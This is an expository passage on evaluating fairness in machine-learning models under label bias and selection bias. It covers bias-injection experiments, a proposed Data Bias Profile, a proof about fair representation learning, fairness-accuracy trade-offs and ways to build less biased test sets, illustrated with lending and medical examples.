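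Checking a model's predictions against the recorded labels does not reveal label bias either. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of an outcome have that outcome. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) tests calibration on synthetic data, where the true outcomes are known. As the label bias grew, the predictions for the affected group moved further from the true outcomes but stayed calibrated against the recorded labels.

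Even when nobody can measure the label bias, an analyst may be able to work out how much of it would change the conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2020) proposes this kind of sensitivity analysis. One of its datasets comes from a state sentencing commission whose risk tool appeared to overestimate the risk that white offenders would reoffend. As an invented example, suppose the tool gives a group of white offenders a 50% chance of reoffending and police rearrest 45% of them. If police miss one in ten of those who reoffend, the true rate is 50% and the tool did not overestimate. A criminologist may be able to judge whether police miss that many, even if nobody knows the exact figure.

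Investigators can also write their assumptions as a formal model. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) does this in a programming language that combines logic with probabilities. For label bias, the user specifies the chance that a positive label becomes negative and the chance of the reverse, for each of two groups. Separate templates cover errors in the features and historical bias. Investigators still can't tell from the data whether the assumptions are true, but critics can see exactly which number they disagree with.

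### Which biases do the most damage

An investigator who suspects several problems needs to know which to pursue first. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared three of them by bias injection, which means deliberately adding a known bias to data. They trained models for accuracy alone on five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. For each dataset, they designated one group as disadvantaged, then either removed some of that group from the training and validation data or switched some of its positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged.

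The table shows the equal opportunity difference (the gap in true positive rates), averaged over ten runs. Proxy strength means subgroup separability, measured by AUC. The tabular results are for logistic regression, and two other types of model gave broadly similar results.

| Dataset (attribute) | Proxy strength | No added bias | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives switched | All positives switched |
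|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays (gender) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult (marital status) | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime in US communities (race) | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult (gender) | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images (skin type) | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German Credit (age) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
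| COMPAS (race) | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, US census data on employment (race) | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In the Adult dataset, removing 80% of the women from training barely changed the gender gap, but switching 20% of women's positive (high-income) labels to negative raised it from 0.08 to 0.21. The switch affected far fewer records, about 0.7% of the data compared with about 26%, because few women in Adult have high incomes. After the switch, the model recognised 40% of high-earning women, about the same as a model trained without any women (41%).

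Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field has overemphasized underrepresentation in training data. They warn against using this result to justify neglecting inclusion, and suggest that scarce data about disadvantaged groups would often be more useful for testing than for training. The result probably depends on how similar the groups are. A model trained only on men can still predict women's incomes fairly well if education and working hours predict income similarly for both. A model trained only on men's scans would have more trouble with a disease that looks different in women's scans. Removing all women significantly widened the gap on the chest X-rays, though only to 0.06.

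A bolder claim in the same work is that when 20% of a group's positive labels are wrong, leaving the group out of training may be better for its members. The evidence for this is weak. Leaving the group out reduced the average gap in six of the eight comparisons, but the reduction was larger than its standard deviation only for Adult by marital status. In that case, leaving the group out also reduced the gap when the labels were untouched.

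The link with proxy strength is better supported. Jones and colleagues found that label bias does most harm when proxy strength is above 0.9, but their evidence came only from chest X-rays. Ceccon and colleagues found the largest gaps above 0.9 in tabular data too. They also removed features from Adult and Folktables one at a time, starting with the one most closely related to the sensitive attribute, and found that switching labels widened the gap less as proxy strength fell. Differences between types of data cannot explain this result, because the comparison stays within one dataset, but removing features may also make a model worse at predicting the outcome.

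COMPAS shows why a small gap can be misleading. The positive outcome here is not reoffending. When Ceccon and colleagues switched all the positive labels of Black defendants to negative, the gap fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. But the share of non-reoffenders whom the model correctly identified fell from 85% to 22% among white defendants, and from 68% to 7% among Black defendants. Another model, a support vector classifier, identified none in either group, so its gap was zero. Jones and colleagues' theory predicts this widely shared harm for weakly separable groups, but their own experiment did not produce it.

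All these figures measure the effect of added bias. Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets unbiased only in the sense that they are random samples of the original data, so the COMPAS test set still has every fault that Bao and colleagues describe.

### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues also propose a Data Bias Profile, which summarises a dataset in three numbers and needs no outside information. In the formulas, a is the advantaged group and d is the disadvantaged group.

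Representation difference = share of a in the data − share of d

Separation difference = ½ × [(AUC in a − AUC in d) + (xAUC(a, d) − xAUC(d, a))]

Proxy strength = AUC of a classifier that predicts the group from the other features

The separation difference is meant to detect label bias. It uses a model trained on the recorded labels. The AUC within a group is the chance that the model scores a random positive member of the group above a random negative member. The xAUC makes the same comparison across groups, so xAUC(a, d) compares a positive member of a with a negative member of d. Suppose a lending dataset has an AUC of 0.90 in Group A and 0.84 in Group B, a gap of 0.06. The model ranks a good borrower from A above a bad one from B 95% of the time, but a good borrower from B above a bad one from A only 80% of the time, a gap of 0.15. The separation difference is half the sum of these gaps,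 or about 0.1. Wrong labels in Group B could cause this by making its good and bad borrowers harder to distinguish and by lowering the whole group's scores.

To test the three measures, Ceccon and colleagues injected biases again, but this time they split the distorted data at random into training and test sets, as someone without better data would have to. They strengthened proxies by adding a noisy copy of the sensitive attribute as a new feature. On nearly all the datasets, each measure responded to the bias it was meant to detect and hardly at all to the others. The exception was COMPAS, where the separation difference barely rose as label bias increased. Weak proxies don't fully explain this, because the measure worked on Folktables, where proxies are just as weak. The failure matters because COMPAS is the dataset in which researchers have most reason to suspect label bias.

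Two profiles serve as a demonstration.

| | Adult (marital status) | Folktables (race) |
|---|---|---|
| Representation difference | −0.04 | 0.78 |
| Separation difference | high | low |
| Proxy strength | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Equal opportunity difference after ordinary training | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The model trained on Adult is far less fair than the one trained on Folktables, even though Adult's two groups are almost equal in size and the disadvantaged group makes up only 11% of Folktables. Checking only representation would therefore raise concern about Folktables rather than Adult. The profiles also suggested that weakening the proxies would help on Adult but not on Folktables. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the feature most closely related to the sensitive attribute, unfairness fell sharply on Adult and hardly changed on Folktables. But two datasets can only illustrate the idea, and Ceccon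 and colleagues describe the profile as a proof of concept.

The profile has no thresholds, so nobody can say whether a separation difference of 0.1 is mild or severe. For now it is useful only for comparing datasets. It covers three kinds of bias and omits others, such as errors in the features and missing variables. It also assumes that the sensitive attribute has two values.

A more basic limit, which Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge, is that the profile may not distinguish a distorted dataset from an accurate record of groups that differ. The separation difference is especially prone to this problem. If one group really has fewer positive outcomes, a model that can tell the groups apart will tend to give everyone in that group lower scores. The group's positive members will then often rank below negative members of the other group, and the separation difference will rise even if every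 label is correct. So although the injection experiments show that adding label bias raises the measure, a high value in an untouched dataset may have another cause.

Another approach searches for individual suspicious labels instead of summarising the whole dataset. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) does this by estimating how much each training example affects a model. It tests the method on handwritten digits and CheXpert chest X-rays, using labels that the researchers had switched themselves. Errors in real records may follow other patterns, such as doctors missing mainly the early cases in one group, and these could be harder to find.

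Ceccon and colleagues advise practitioners to look for several possible outcome variables and to use expert knowledge to choose between them. This can reveal problems that a single set of labels hides. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, could show bias in the health-cost algorithm only because they also had records of patients' illnesses. Some researchers ask people about their own offending, which Bao and colleagues say makes measurements of crime and violence more accurate. ProPublica built its file from public records, which don't include such answers.

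## Why a test set drawn like the training data can mislead

A random split passes any bias in the training data on to the test data. How misleading the test results are depends on the kind of bias and the metric. The effect is easy to measure in the lending example because we know who is really creditworthy.

As before, Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 50 in each group are creditworthy. Suppose the bank has recorded 20 of the creditworthy members of Group B as bad risks. A truthful model approves exactly the applicants who are creditworthy, while a copying model approves exactly those the bank recorded as creditworthy and so refuses those 20 people.

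| | Truthful model, scored on bank's records | Copying model, scored on bank's records | Truthful model, scored on the truth | Copying model, scored on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| SPD | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

On the bank's records, the truthful model appears to make 20 mistakes. All 20 are among the 70 members of Group B whom the bank recorded as bad risks, so the false positive rate is 20/70, or 0.29, compared with zero in Group A. A researcher who relied on accuracy and the equalized odds difference would reject the truthful model, which makes no mistakes, and choose one that refuses 40% of Group B's creditworthy applicants. A larger test set from the same files would not help, because it would contain errors at the same rate.

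The copying model can only get a perfect score if the bank's errors follow a pattern. For instance, if the bank had underrated everyone in Group B with a short credit history, a model could learn that rule and apply it to new applicants. If the errors were random, no model could predict them, and the truthful model's 90% would be the best possible score. Favier and colleagues' definition of label bias covers only errors that don't depend on a person's other features, so it excludes the errors that a model can copy most exactly.

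The SPD ranks the two models correctly because it ignores recorded outcomes. Favier and colleagues prove that, in general, a model's SPD is the same on data distorted by label bias as in the fair world, because label bias leaves people's features unchanged. But the SPD is a useful guide here only because the groups have equal base rates.

The equal opportunity difference is zero for both models, so it can't distinguish them, but at least it doesn't penalise the truthful one. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) show why in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* If a bank mislabels good borrowers as bad at random within a group, those still recorded as good are a random sample of the group's good borrowers, so the true positive rate stays the same. Mislabelling bad borrowers as good does change it. If a quarter of a group's recorded good borrowers are really bad risks, a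 model with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 would appear to have a true positive rate of 0.65.

### The same problem in medical images

Wrong labels can also hide a growing gap between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests models that outline regions of an image by adding errors to one group's labels and scoring the models against both the clean and the distorted labels. It reports that on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, raising the level of bias from 50% to 75% reduced the gap measured with the distorted labels from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap, measured with the clean labels, rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

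In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) found a naturally occurring case of this problem in CSpineSeg, a collection of neck MRI scans in which the task is to mark the vertebrae and the discs between them. Experts had labelled about 40% of the scans. A model trained on their labels had labelled the rest, and nobody had checked its output.

Juni and colleagues trained a new model on both kinds of label. On a random test set of 228 scans with the same mixture of labels, it had an average Dice score of 0.947, where 1 means perfect overlap with the label. On the 76 test scans with expert labels, it scored 0.897. They then rebuilt the dataset's labelling process by training a second model on expert labels alone, and used its output as the reference for the same 76 scans. The first model's predictions scored 0.973 against these machine labels. Both models had learned partly from the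 same expert labels, so they tended to make the same mistakes, and those mistakes counted as correct.

The fairness result changed too. None of the 63 tests for differences by sex, race or age was statistically significant against expert labels, but 11 were against machine labels, all for age. The gap between the best and worst age groups was smaller with machine labels, at 0.6 points instead of 2.7, but scores within each age group varied only about a quarter as much, which made the gap easier to detect. Juni and colleagues consider both gaps too small to matter clinically. Their evidence comes from one hospital and a small expert-labelled test set, but the comparison isolates the effect of the reference labels because nothing else changed.

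### When people are missing

Now suppose the bank's records are correct but omit 25 of the 50 creditworthy members of Group B. The truthful model has 100% accuracy and an equalized odds difference of zero, as it should. But it approves 50 of 100 people in Group A and 25 of 75 in Group B, so its SPD rises from 0 to 0.17. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, use the same proportions to show that a demographic parity requirement can rule out a perfect model.

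The theorem by Favier and colleagues explains why such a gap lasts. When a group's creditworthy members are missing from the data, so are the features associated with creditworthiness, such as steady incomes. A model that is right about every individual will then correctly give the remaining members of the group lower scores on average. Collecting more data through the same process does not shrink the gap. When selection disadvantages only one group, the gap disappears only if the features are unrelated to the outcome, which would make the model useless. If selection distorts both groups in the same direction, the gaps may happen to cancel.

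A method that closes this gap makes the model worse. To approve about half of the 75 remaining members of Group B, the bank would have to accept 12 who are not creditworthy. If it applied the same rule to all 100 members, it would approve 62, compared with 50 in Group A. The SPD would be −0.12, so correcting a gap that existed only in the bank's files would create a real one in favor of Group B.

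The two distortions therefore affect different metrics. Wrong labels made the truthful model look bad on accuracy and equalized odds, while people missing from the data made it look bad on statistical parity difference (SPD). Researchers can't rely on one metric in every case, because the right choice depends on what is wrong with the data.

### The futility proof

Jones and colleagues prove a more general result about fair representation learning, which removes group information from a model's features. When the test set comes from the same distribution as the training data, removing this information can't achieve anything without also losing information that is useful for the task.

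The proof uses mutual information, written I(U; V), which measures how much knowing U tells us about V. It is zero when the two are independent. R_ordinary stands for the internal features from ordinary training and R_fair for those from fair representation learning. As before, X_Z stands for the signs of the condition in the input, X_A for the signs of group membership, A for the sensitive attribute and Y for the label. Jones and colleagues then define two properties:

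Effective: I(A; R_ordinary) > I(A; R_fair) = 0, on the training data

Harmless: I(Y; R_fair) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A), on the test data

Fair representation learning is effective if ordinary training would have encoded information about the group and the method removes all of it. It is harmless if the remaining features contain as much information about the label as the whole input does.

1. Ordinary training, done properly, uses the features that help to predict the label and ignores the others. In an unbiased dataset, X_A adds nothing to X_Z, so the ordinary model ignores X_A and there is no group information to remove. The method can be effective only if the training data are biased.
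2. Features that carry no information about the group can't depend on X_A. At most, they contain what X_Z says about the label.
3. The information in the whole input is I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z), where the second term is what X_A adds once we know X_Z. The fair features lack this term, so they can be harmless only if it is zero, which means that the test data are unbiased.
4. A method that is both effective and harmless therefore needs biased training data and unbiased test data. After a random split the two have the same distribution, so no method can be both.

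The dataset determines which property fails. If it is unbiased, fair representation learning has no bias to correct. If it is biased, the method removes information that helps predict the labels in the test set, even though that information may be useless or harmful elsewhere. This would explain why the method has performed poorly on test sets drawn from the same distribution as the training data, as Jones and colleagues also found in their own experiments.

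The first step does not always hold, because ordinary training can encode group information even when the dataset is unbiased. Suppose an applicant's features reveal creditworthiness perfectly, and 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B are creditworthy. This dataset is unbiased by the definition, because group membership adds no information about creditworthiness beyond what the features provide. But any internal features that identify creditworthy people also carry some information about group membership, because creditworthiness is more common in Group A.

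The conclusion still holds, because a shorter argument avoids this step. If the fair features were harmless, an ideal model could make the best possible predictions from them alone. Those predictions would contain no group information, because the features contain none. An ordinary model that encoded only what it needed for those predictions would have contained no group information in the first place.

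### How far the proof reaches

Both versions of the proof assume an ideal learner with unlimited data. A real model may pick up irrelevant group information because it has seen too few examples or has not trained for long enough. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that fair representation learning could then help even on unbiased data, by steering the model away from useless features. They doubt that this matters for large models trained on large datasets, but it remains possible for small ones. Some experiments with a random split could therefore still show an improvement, but the proof implies that removing bias would not be the explanation.

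The proof is also about information, and a model can lose information without changing any of its decisions. Suppose the bank that recorded 20 of Group B's 50 creditworthy members as bad risks made those errors at random, and that the features reveal who is creditworthy. A model that uses group membership will learn that a creditworthy applicant has a 100% chance of a good record in Group A and 60% in Group B. A model without group information will predict 80% for both. Those probabilities fit the bank's records less well, but with a threshold of 50% both models approve the same people and have the same accuracy.

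The method may also help one group at another's expense. The proof applies to information about everyone's labels combined, so it doesn't show that every group must lose.

The result otherwise holds for any type of neural network and covers more than the three mechanisms of bias that Jones and colleagues list. It would apply, for example, if doctors labelled identical scans differently depending on the patient's group. Some versions of fair representation learning remove group information only among people with the same label, which corresponds to equalized odds instead of demographic parity. Jones and colleagues say that similar results can be derived for these versions, but they don't give a proof. A simpler argument covers any method that restricts training. An ideal learner without the restriction could have chosen the same model, so the restriction can't improve the score the learner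 is trained to optimize when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

The futility proof doesn't say how large the loss will be. For demographic parity, Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, provide a minimum that holds for any method:

error rate in Group A + error rate in Group B ≥ difference in base rates

If a model approves 50% of a group in which 30% have a positive outcome, it must be wrong about at least 20% of that group. If it approves equal shares of two groups with different base rates, its approval rate must differ from at least one of those base rates, and its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the base rates.

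In the bank's distorted records, the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. The truthful model has error rates of 0 in Group A and 0.2 in Group B, which add up to the minimum possible for a model with equal approval rates. It still looks ten points less accurate than the copying model on these records. The theorem is correct, but the errors counted here are cases where the bank was wrong and the model's prediction differed from the bank's record.

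### Is there a trade-off between fairness and accuracy?

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) argue in *Unlocking Fairness* that researchers often blame biased labels for unfairness when they design a method, then treat the same labels as the truth when they test it. They are objecting to an assumption many researchers have made, that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. The reasoning behind that assumption is that ordinary training picks the most accurate model available, and a fairness requirement leaves fewer models to choose from.

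To separate the two, they needed data with both a biased and an unbiased label for each person. They simulated some datasets from scratch, with true outcomes that did not depend on the sensitive attribute. For others, they used COMPAS, treated its record of reoffending as the truth and then added label bias. In most of the COMPAS tests, they also removed some people from the data so that the groups had equal base rates.

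Wick and colleagues compared six classifiers. One was an ordinary model trained on biased labels, one had access to the unbiased labels, and one guessed at random. The other three were designed to select both groups at equal rates. One of these was trained on reweighted data, one with a penalty for unequal rates on the training data, and one with the same penalty applied to a separate set of unlabelled people. The researchers measured fairness as the ratio of the two groups' selection rates. Instead of plain accuracy, they used the F1 score averaged over the two classes. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. They repeated each experiment ten times.

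In one test on COMPAS, Wick and colleagues set the parameter that controls the chance of label bias to 0.25 and varied how strongly the models enforced equal selection rates. The fairer models were less accurate when scored on the biased labels but more accurate when scored on the unbiased labels. The advantage of the fair models over the ordinary one grew as the label bias increased.

They then held label bias at 20% and added selection bias to the training data by making positive cases from the protected group rarer. The ordinary model became unfair to the protected group. The reweighed model and the one with a penalty on the training data overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. Favier and colleagues' theorem explains why: these methods were closing a gap that a correct model should show on the selected data, as the bank did when it approved 62 members of Group B. The model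 that used unlabelled people stayed close to equal rates throughout. Its penalty applied to people whom selection bias had not affected, and a real bank might struggle to find such a group.

NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper and published its peer reviews. One reviewer complained that all the experiments used synthetic data. This is true of the bias, since even the COMPAS tests relied on simulated errors. Another suspected a straw man, believing that researchers already knew the trade-off concerned accuracy "as measured on incorrect and biased data" and that prominent papers said so. After reading the authors' response, this reviewer conceded that the confusion might be more common than they had thought.

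Wick and colleagues admit that their conclusion can look circular, because they assume that the truth is fair. They reply that making a model fairer doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the truth, since a model that guesses at random is also fair. In their experiments, some standard methods moved in the right direction under label bias, and some overshot under selection bias.

### When a fairness requirement recovers the truth

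Blum and Stangl give a proof for one such case. Suppose 300 applicants belong to Group A and 100 to Group B, and half of each group have strong applications. Of the strong applicants, 80% are creditworthy, compared with 20% of the weak ones. The bank has recorded a random half of Group B's creditworthy members as bad risks.

Only 40% of Group B's strong applicants now have a good record, so an ordinary model that can tell the groups apart will approve strong applicants in Group A and refuse everyone in Group B. If the model must also have equal true positive rates on the bank's own records, it can refuse all of Group B only by refusing all of Group A. That would make it much less accurate, because Group A is larger and its records are right. The most accurate option left is to approve the strong applicants in both groups, which is also the best rule for the true outcomes.

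| | Correct according to the bank's records | Correct according to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 315 of 400 (79%) | 290 of 400 (73%) |
| Training with equal true positive rates | 305 of 400 (76%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

Fairness actually raises accuracy by more than seven points, but a test on the bank's records would show the familiar trade-off, with fairness lowering accuracy by more than two points. This is consistent with the futility argument, which concerns only the first column.

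The theorem holds under strong conditions. The best rule must approve the same share of both groups and be wrong equally often in each, the bias must be random among people with the same group and outcome, and the data must be unlimited. Group B must also be small enough, or the outcomes predictable enough, that Group A's data still lead the model to the best rule. If Group B makes up at most a quarter of the population, this last requirement is met whenever the best rule is wrong about fewer than a third of people, however strong the bias. Sharma and Deshpande prove that the exact conditions are both necessary and sufficient in this setting, and extend the result to cases where some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others'.

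Even someone who knows that a fairness requirement could improve accuracy has to know the type of bias before choosing one. Equalized odds would have excluded the best rule here, for the same reason that it penalised the correct model in the first example.

Some evidence also comes from real labels. *ABCFair* (2024) reports a trade-off between fairness and accuracy when it scores models on biased labels for school performance, and the opposite when it scores them on less biased labels for the same students.

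### When the trade-off is real

Enforcing fairness may still reduce accuracy. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) shows mathematically that for any biased dataset there are ideal distributions on which the fairest model is also the most accurate, but this is not evidence that such a distribution describes the real world. When Wick and colleagues kept the original base rates in COMPAS, enforcing equal selection rates at first reduced accuracy even on the labels they treated as true. It improved accuracy only once they had added enough label bias to outweigh the original difference between the groups.

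Conversely, there can be no trade-off between fairness and accuracy even when the labels are right. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) points out that the usual argument for a trade-off assumes nobody can make the model more accurate for the worst-off group. Researchers sometimes can, for example by collecting more data, and can then improve both fairness and accuracy. The trade-off applies to a model that is already as good as its data allow.

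A different reply is that fairness may be a requirement whatever the truth is. US employment guidelines include a four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of another group's is a sign of adverse impact. An employer that wants to satisfy the rule has to compare selection rates even if its records are perfect. Favier and colleagues call this approach the legal constraint framework and accept that it makes a trade-off inevitable. They prefer the fair world framework, and cite legal scholars who argue that no strict mathematical formula can capture the legal definition of discrimination. This is a reason not to treat a metric as the law, but an organisation that has adopted a numerical rule still has to follow it. It should be careful when estimating how much accuracy it loses by doing so. In the first lending example, equal approval rates appear to lower accuracy by ten points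 but don't actually lower it.

The most practical objection is that people may use the model on the same biased distribution. Jones and colleagues themselves advise against removing group information when the training and deployment distributions will be the same. This advice is persuasive when the data accurately record an unfair situation that will continue, as at the skin clinic that one group struggles to reach. A same-distribution test set then gives the right estimate of how many future patients the model will diagnose correctly, and a model designed for equal access could miss cancers in the patients who actually come.

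It is much less persuasive when the labels are wrong. If the bank keeps recording good borrowers in Group B as bad risks, the copying model will keep scoring 100% while refusing people who would have repaid their loans.

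## Finding or building a less biased test set

A bank can catch a model that copies the errors in its files only if it has better information about at least some applicants. Researchers can look for a second, fairer label for the same people, simulate data in which they know the truth, check a small sample carefully, or rebalance the data they have. If none of these is possible, they can calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to change the conclusion. Data from another bank or hospital can also help, though it may have its own biases.

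### Two labels for the same students

The most direct test is to train a model on biased labels and score it on fairer labels for the same people. Lenders and Calders (2023) built a dataset for this purpose in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, and Lenders (2024) describes it in more detail in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*. The dataset started with public data on 856 high school students, including whether each passed an exam. Lenders and Calders treated the exam results as the fairer labels because every student had taken the exam and teachers usually mark to a fixed scheme.

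To get biased labels, Lenders and Calders asked volunteers to predict students' grades. Each volunteer saw eight student profiles, each with a boy's or girl's name and details such as study time, then ranked the students and guessed their grades. Some volunteers first saw material suggesting that boys do worse, such as profiles of two boys with low grades and a girl with a high one. Lenders and Calders then converted the rankings into pass and fail labels.

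| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 361 of 428 (84%) | 346 of 428 (81%) |
| Volunteers' label: pass | 324 of 428 (76%) | 248 of 428 (58%) |
| Passed the exam, but volunteers' label is fail | 54 of 361 (15%) | 105 of 346 (30%) |
| Failed the exam, but volunteers' label is pass | 17 of 67 (25%) | 7 of 82 (9%) |

The volunteers' errors depended on more than sex. Among students who studied for less than two hours, 36% of the boys and 32% of the girls had passed the exam but got a fail label. The rates were similar, but twice as many boys as girls studied so little, so a prejudice against lazy students hurt boys more. A model could learn this error even if its data didn't include sex. Simulations that switch labels at random within a group don't reproduce such patterns.

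Lenders trained models on the volunteers' labels with four mitigation methods. Two looked effective when scored on those same labels: massaging, a form of relabelling, and a method that retrains a model with different weights on the examples until it meets a fairness constraint. When scored on the exam results, both narrowed the gap between boys' and girls' pass rates but made the models less accurate at identifying the students who deserved to pass.

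*ABCFair* tested ten methods and found that those with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the volunteers' labels did worse on the exam results. This makes sense, because predicting the volunteers' labels well partly means copying their prejudices. But the finding comes from plots of results on one small dataset, averaged over five random splits. It is good evidence that the ranking of methods can reverse, but not that it usually does.

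Both sets of results should also be read with caution because 83% of the students passed the exam. A model that predicted a pass for every student would be 83% accurate on the exam results and have no gap between boys and girls. A method can therefore gain accuracy on these labels just by predicting more passes, so researchers who use the dataset should include this constant model as a baseline.

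The dataset is also less natural than it seems, because the volunteers had no real decision to make and the researchers deliberately encouraged some of the bias. Lenders warns that the exam results are fair only in a limited sense, since some families can afford tutors and others can't. Still, few alternatives exist. The health-cost study by Obermeyer and colleagues had two outcomes for the same patients, but *ABCFair* describes datasets with two sets of labels as rare and often small.

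### Synthetic data

In a simulation, researchers know everyone's true outcome and can set the amount of bias. Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, provide a generator for such data. In simplified form, its main equations are:

resources = random variation − b₁ · A

recorded resources = resources − b₂ · A + noise

score = a₁ · resources − a₂ · Q − b₃ · A + noise

recorded score = score − b₄ · A + noise

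A is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. Resources could be a salary or a skill, and Q is another feature, such as the part of the city where a person lives. The true outcome is positive if the score is above a threshold, and the recorded outcome depends on the recorded score in the same way. Setting any b to zero removes the bias it controls. The generator can also leave out members of the disadvantaged group or hide the resources from the model.

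Baumann and colleagues use college admissions to show why the source of a gap between groups matters. If one group has lower entrance test scores because it had fewer chances to learn, and the scores are accurate, the bias is historical. In their simulation of this case, hiding group membership from the model changed nothing, because group membership affected the outcome only through skill. Forcing equal admission rates lowered accuracy, and lowered it more when the bias was larger.

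If the groups are equally skilled but the test underrates one of them, the bias is in the measurement (b₂). If the test scores that group 10 points too low, an applicant from it with 65 points is as skilled as one from the other group with 75. A model that is given each applicant's group can correct for this, but without that information it will rate the first applicant as less skilled. Hiding the sensitive attribute can therefore make a model less fair.

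Researchers can't use a simulation to find out which of these explanations is true of their own data. *ProbLog4Fairness* points out that for outcomes, the generator's historical bias and measurement bias are mathematically equivalent. Both lower the disadvantaged group's score (b₃ and b₄), and they differ only in whether the lower score is treated as the true one. Researchers decide this when they choose which column to test against. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) uses a similar generator for loan applications and keeps the true and observed values separate, so the choice is at least visible.

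Some synthetic benchmarks avoid the problem by using a label that nobody could dispute. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) uses images of handwritten digits. Even digits count as eligible and odd digits as ineligible, and a blue or red background stands for the sensitive attribute. The researchers made blue backgrounds rare in the training images, or more common among odd digits, and always tested on a balanced set. They trained about 3,000 models, including seven versions of mitigation methods. All the methods became less fair and less accurate for the blue group as blue images became rarer. These results are optimistic because the researchers chose the best settings on the test set. They also chose settings separately for each metric, so a method's best accuracy and its smallest gap may come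 from different models.

However, a coloured background is a poor model of race or sex, because any network can detect it and it has no history that would link it to other features. Lenders objects more generally that developers tend to simulate the kind of bias their method was designed to remove, which makes the method look better than it is. Testing on a generator that someone else built, with several kinds of bias, reduces this risk. A failure in simulation is more informative than a success, because a method that can't correct the bias it was designed for under ideal conditions is unlikely to do so in a hospital. Adding a known bias to real data is a compromise, since the features are realistic but the bias is not.

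### A small, carefully labelled test set

An organisation that can't correct all its records may be able to check a few hundred. In the neck MRI study by Juni and colleagues, 76 scans with expert labels were enough to show that machine-made labels had inflated a model's measured performance.

The sample has to include people who were refused as well as those who were approved. As Lenders notes, a bank learns who repays only among the applicants it approved. The records of those loans show what borrowers did instead of what the bank thought of them, but they can hide a gap between groups. In the original lending example, the model refused 10 creditworthy applicants in Group A and 20 in Group B, and none of these 30 people would be in the records. Among the people who remain, the model approved every creditworthy applicant in both groups, so the equal opportunity difference falls from 0.2 to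 zero. To measure the gap, the bank would have to find out whether some of the people it refused would repay, for example by lending to a small random sample of them.

One objection to testing a fairness method on unbiased labels is that anyone who has them should train on them instead. The student data support this, since the models that Lenders trained on the exam results were both more accurate and fairer than those trained on the volunteers' labels with a mitigation method. An organisation that can get good labels for everyone should do so, and may then not need mitigation.

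The argument is weaker when good labels are scarce, because measuring a gap takes fewer labels than training a model. Suppose the true positive rates for the two groups are 0.8 and 0.6. With 50 creditworthy people from each group, the bank can estimate the difference to within about 0.18 either way, which is barely enough to show it exists. With 500 from each group, the margin is about 0.06. Training a complex model with hundreds of features could take far more examples.

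But even a few good labels can be useful in training, for instance to set a separate threshold for each group. The bank could use some of its checked records for this and keep the rest for testing. A mitigation method that uses only the biased records should beat a simple model that also uses the checked ones. If it doesn't, the bank would do better to spend its money on checking more records.

Researchers who develop methods hold back good labels for a different reason. They want to know whether a method would work for organisations that have no good labels, so they have to work without them too. Success on the student data supports using the method elsewhere only if the bias there is similar.

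### Test sets balanced by group and outcome

Another common approach is to test on equal numbers of people from each combination of group and outcome. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* examines how much this affects the results of methods that give a language model a person's record as text, usually with some example cases, and ask for a prediction. Earlier studies had reported promising results for such methods, typically on balanced test sets. The researchers drew both balanced test sets and random samples from Adult, each with 512 people. The random samples kept the natural proportions.

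Across the eight methods, moving from balanced to natural test sets raised the SPD by 138.4% on average. The average change varied by attribute.

| Average gap across eight methods | Sex, balanced | Sex, natural | Race, balanced | Race, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 0.065 | 0.150 | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.162 |

SPD rises largely because balancing gives both groups a base rate of 50%, whereas in Adult more men than women have high incomes. The earlier lending model, which had equal error rates but an SPD of 0.12, would have an SPD of zero on a balanced test set, even though its decisions about individuals would be the same.

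The equal opportunity difference should not change in this way, because randomly sampling more or fewer people with positive outcomes doesn't change the model's average success rate on them. The difference hardly moved for sex and doubled for race, though chance could explain the doubling. A random sample of 512 people from Adult contains only about 11 high earners who are not white, compared with 128 in the balanced set. If a model correctly identified 60% of high earners whatever their race, random samples would still show an average gap of about 0.12, and balanced samples about 0.05.

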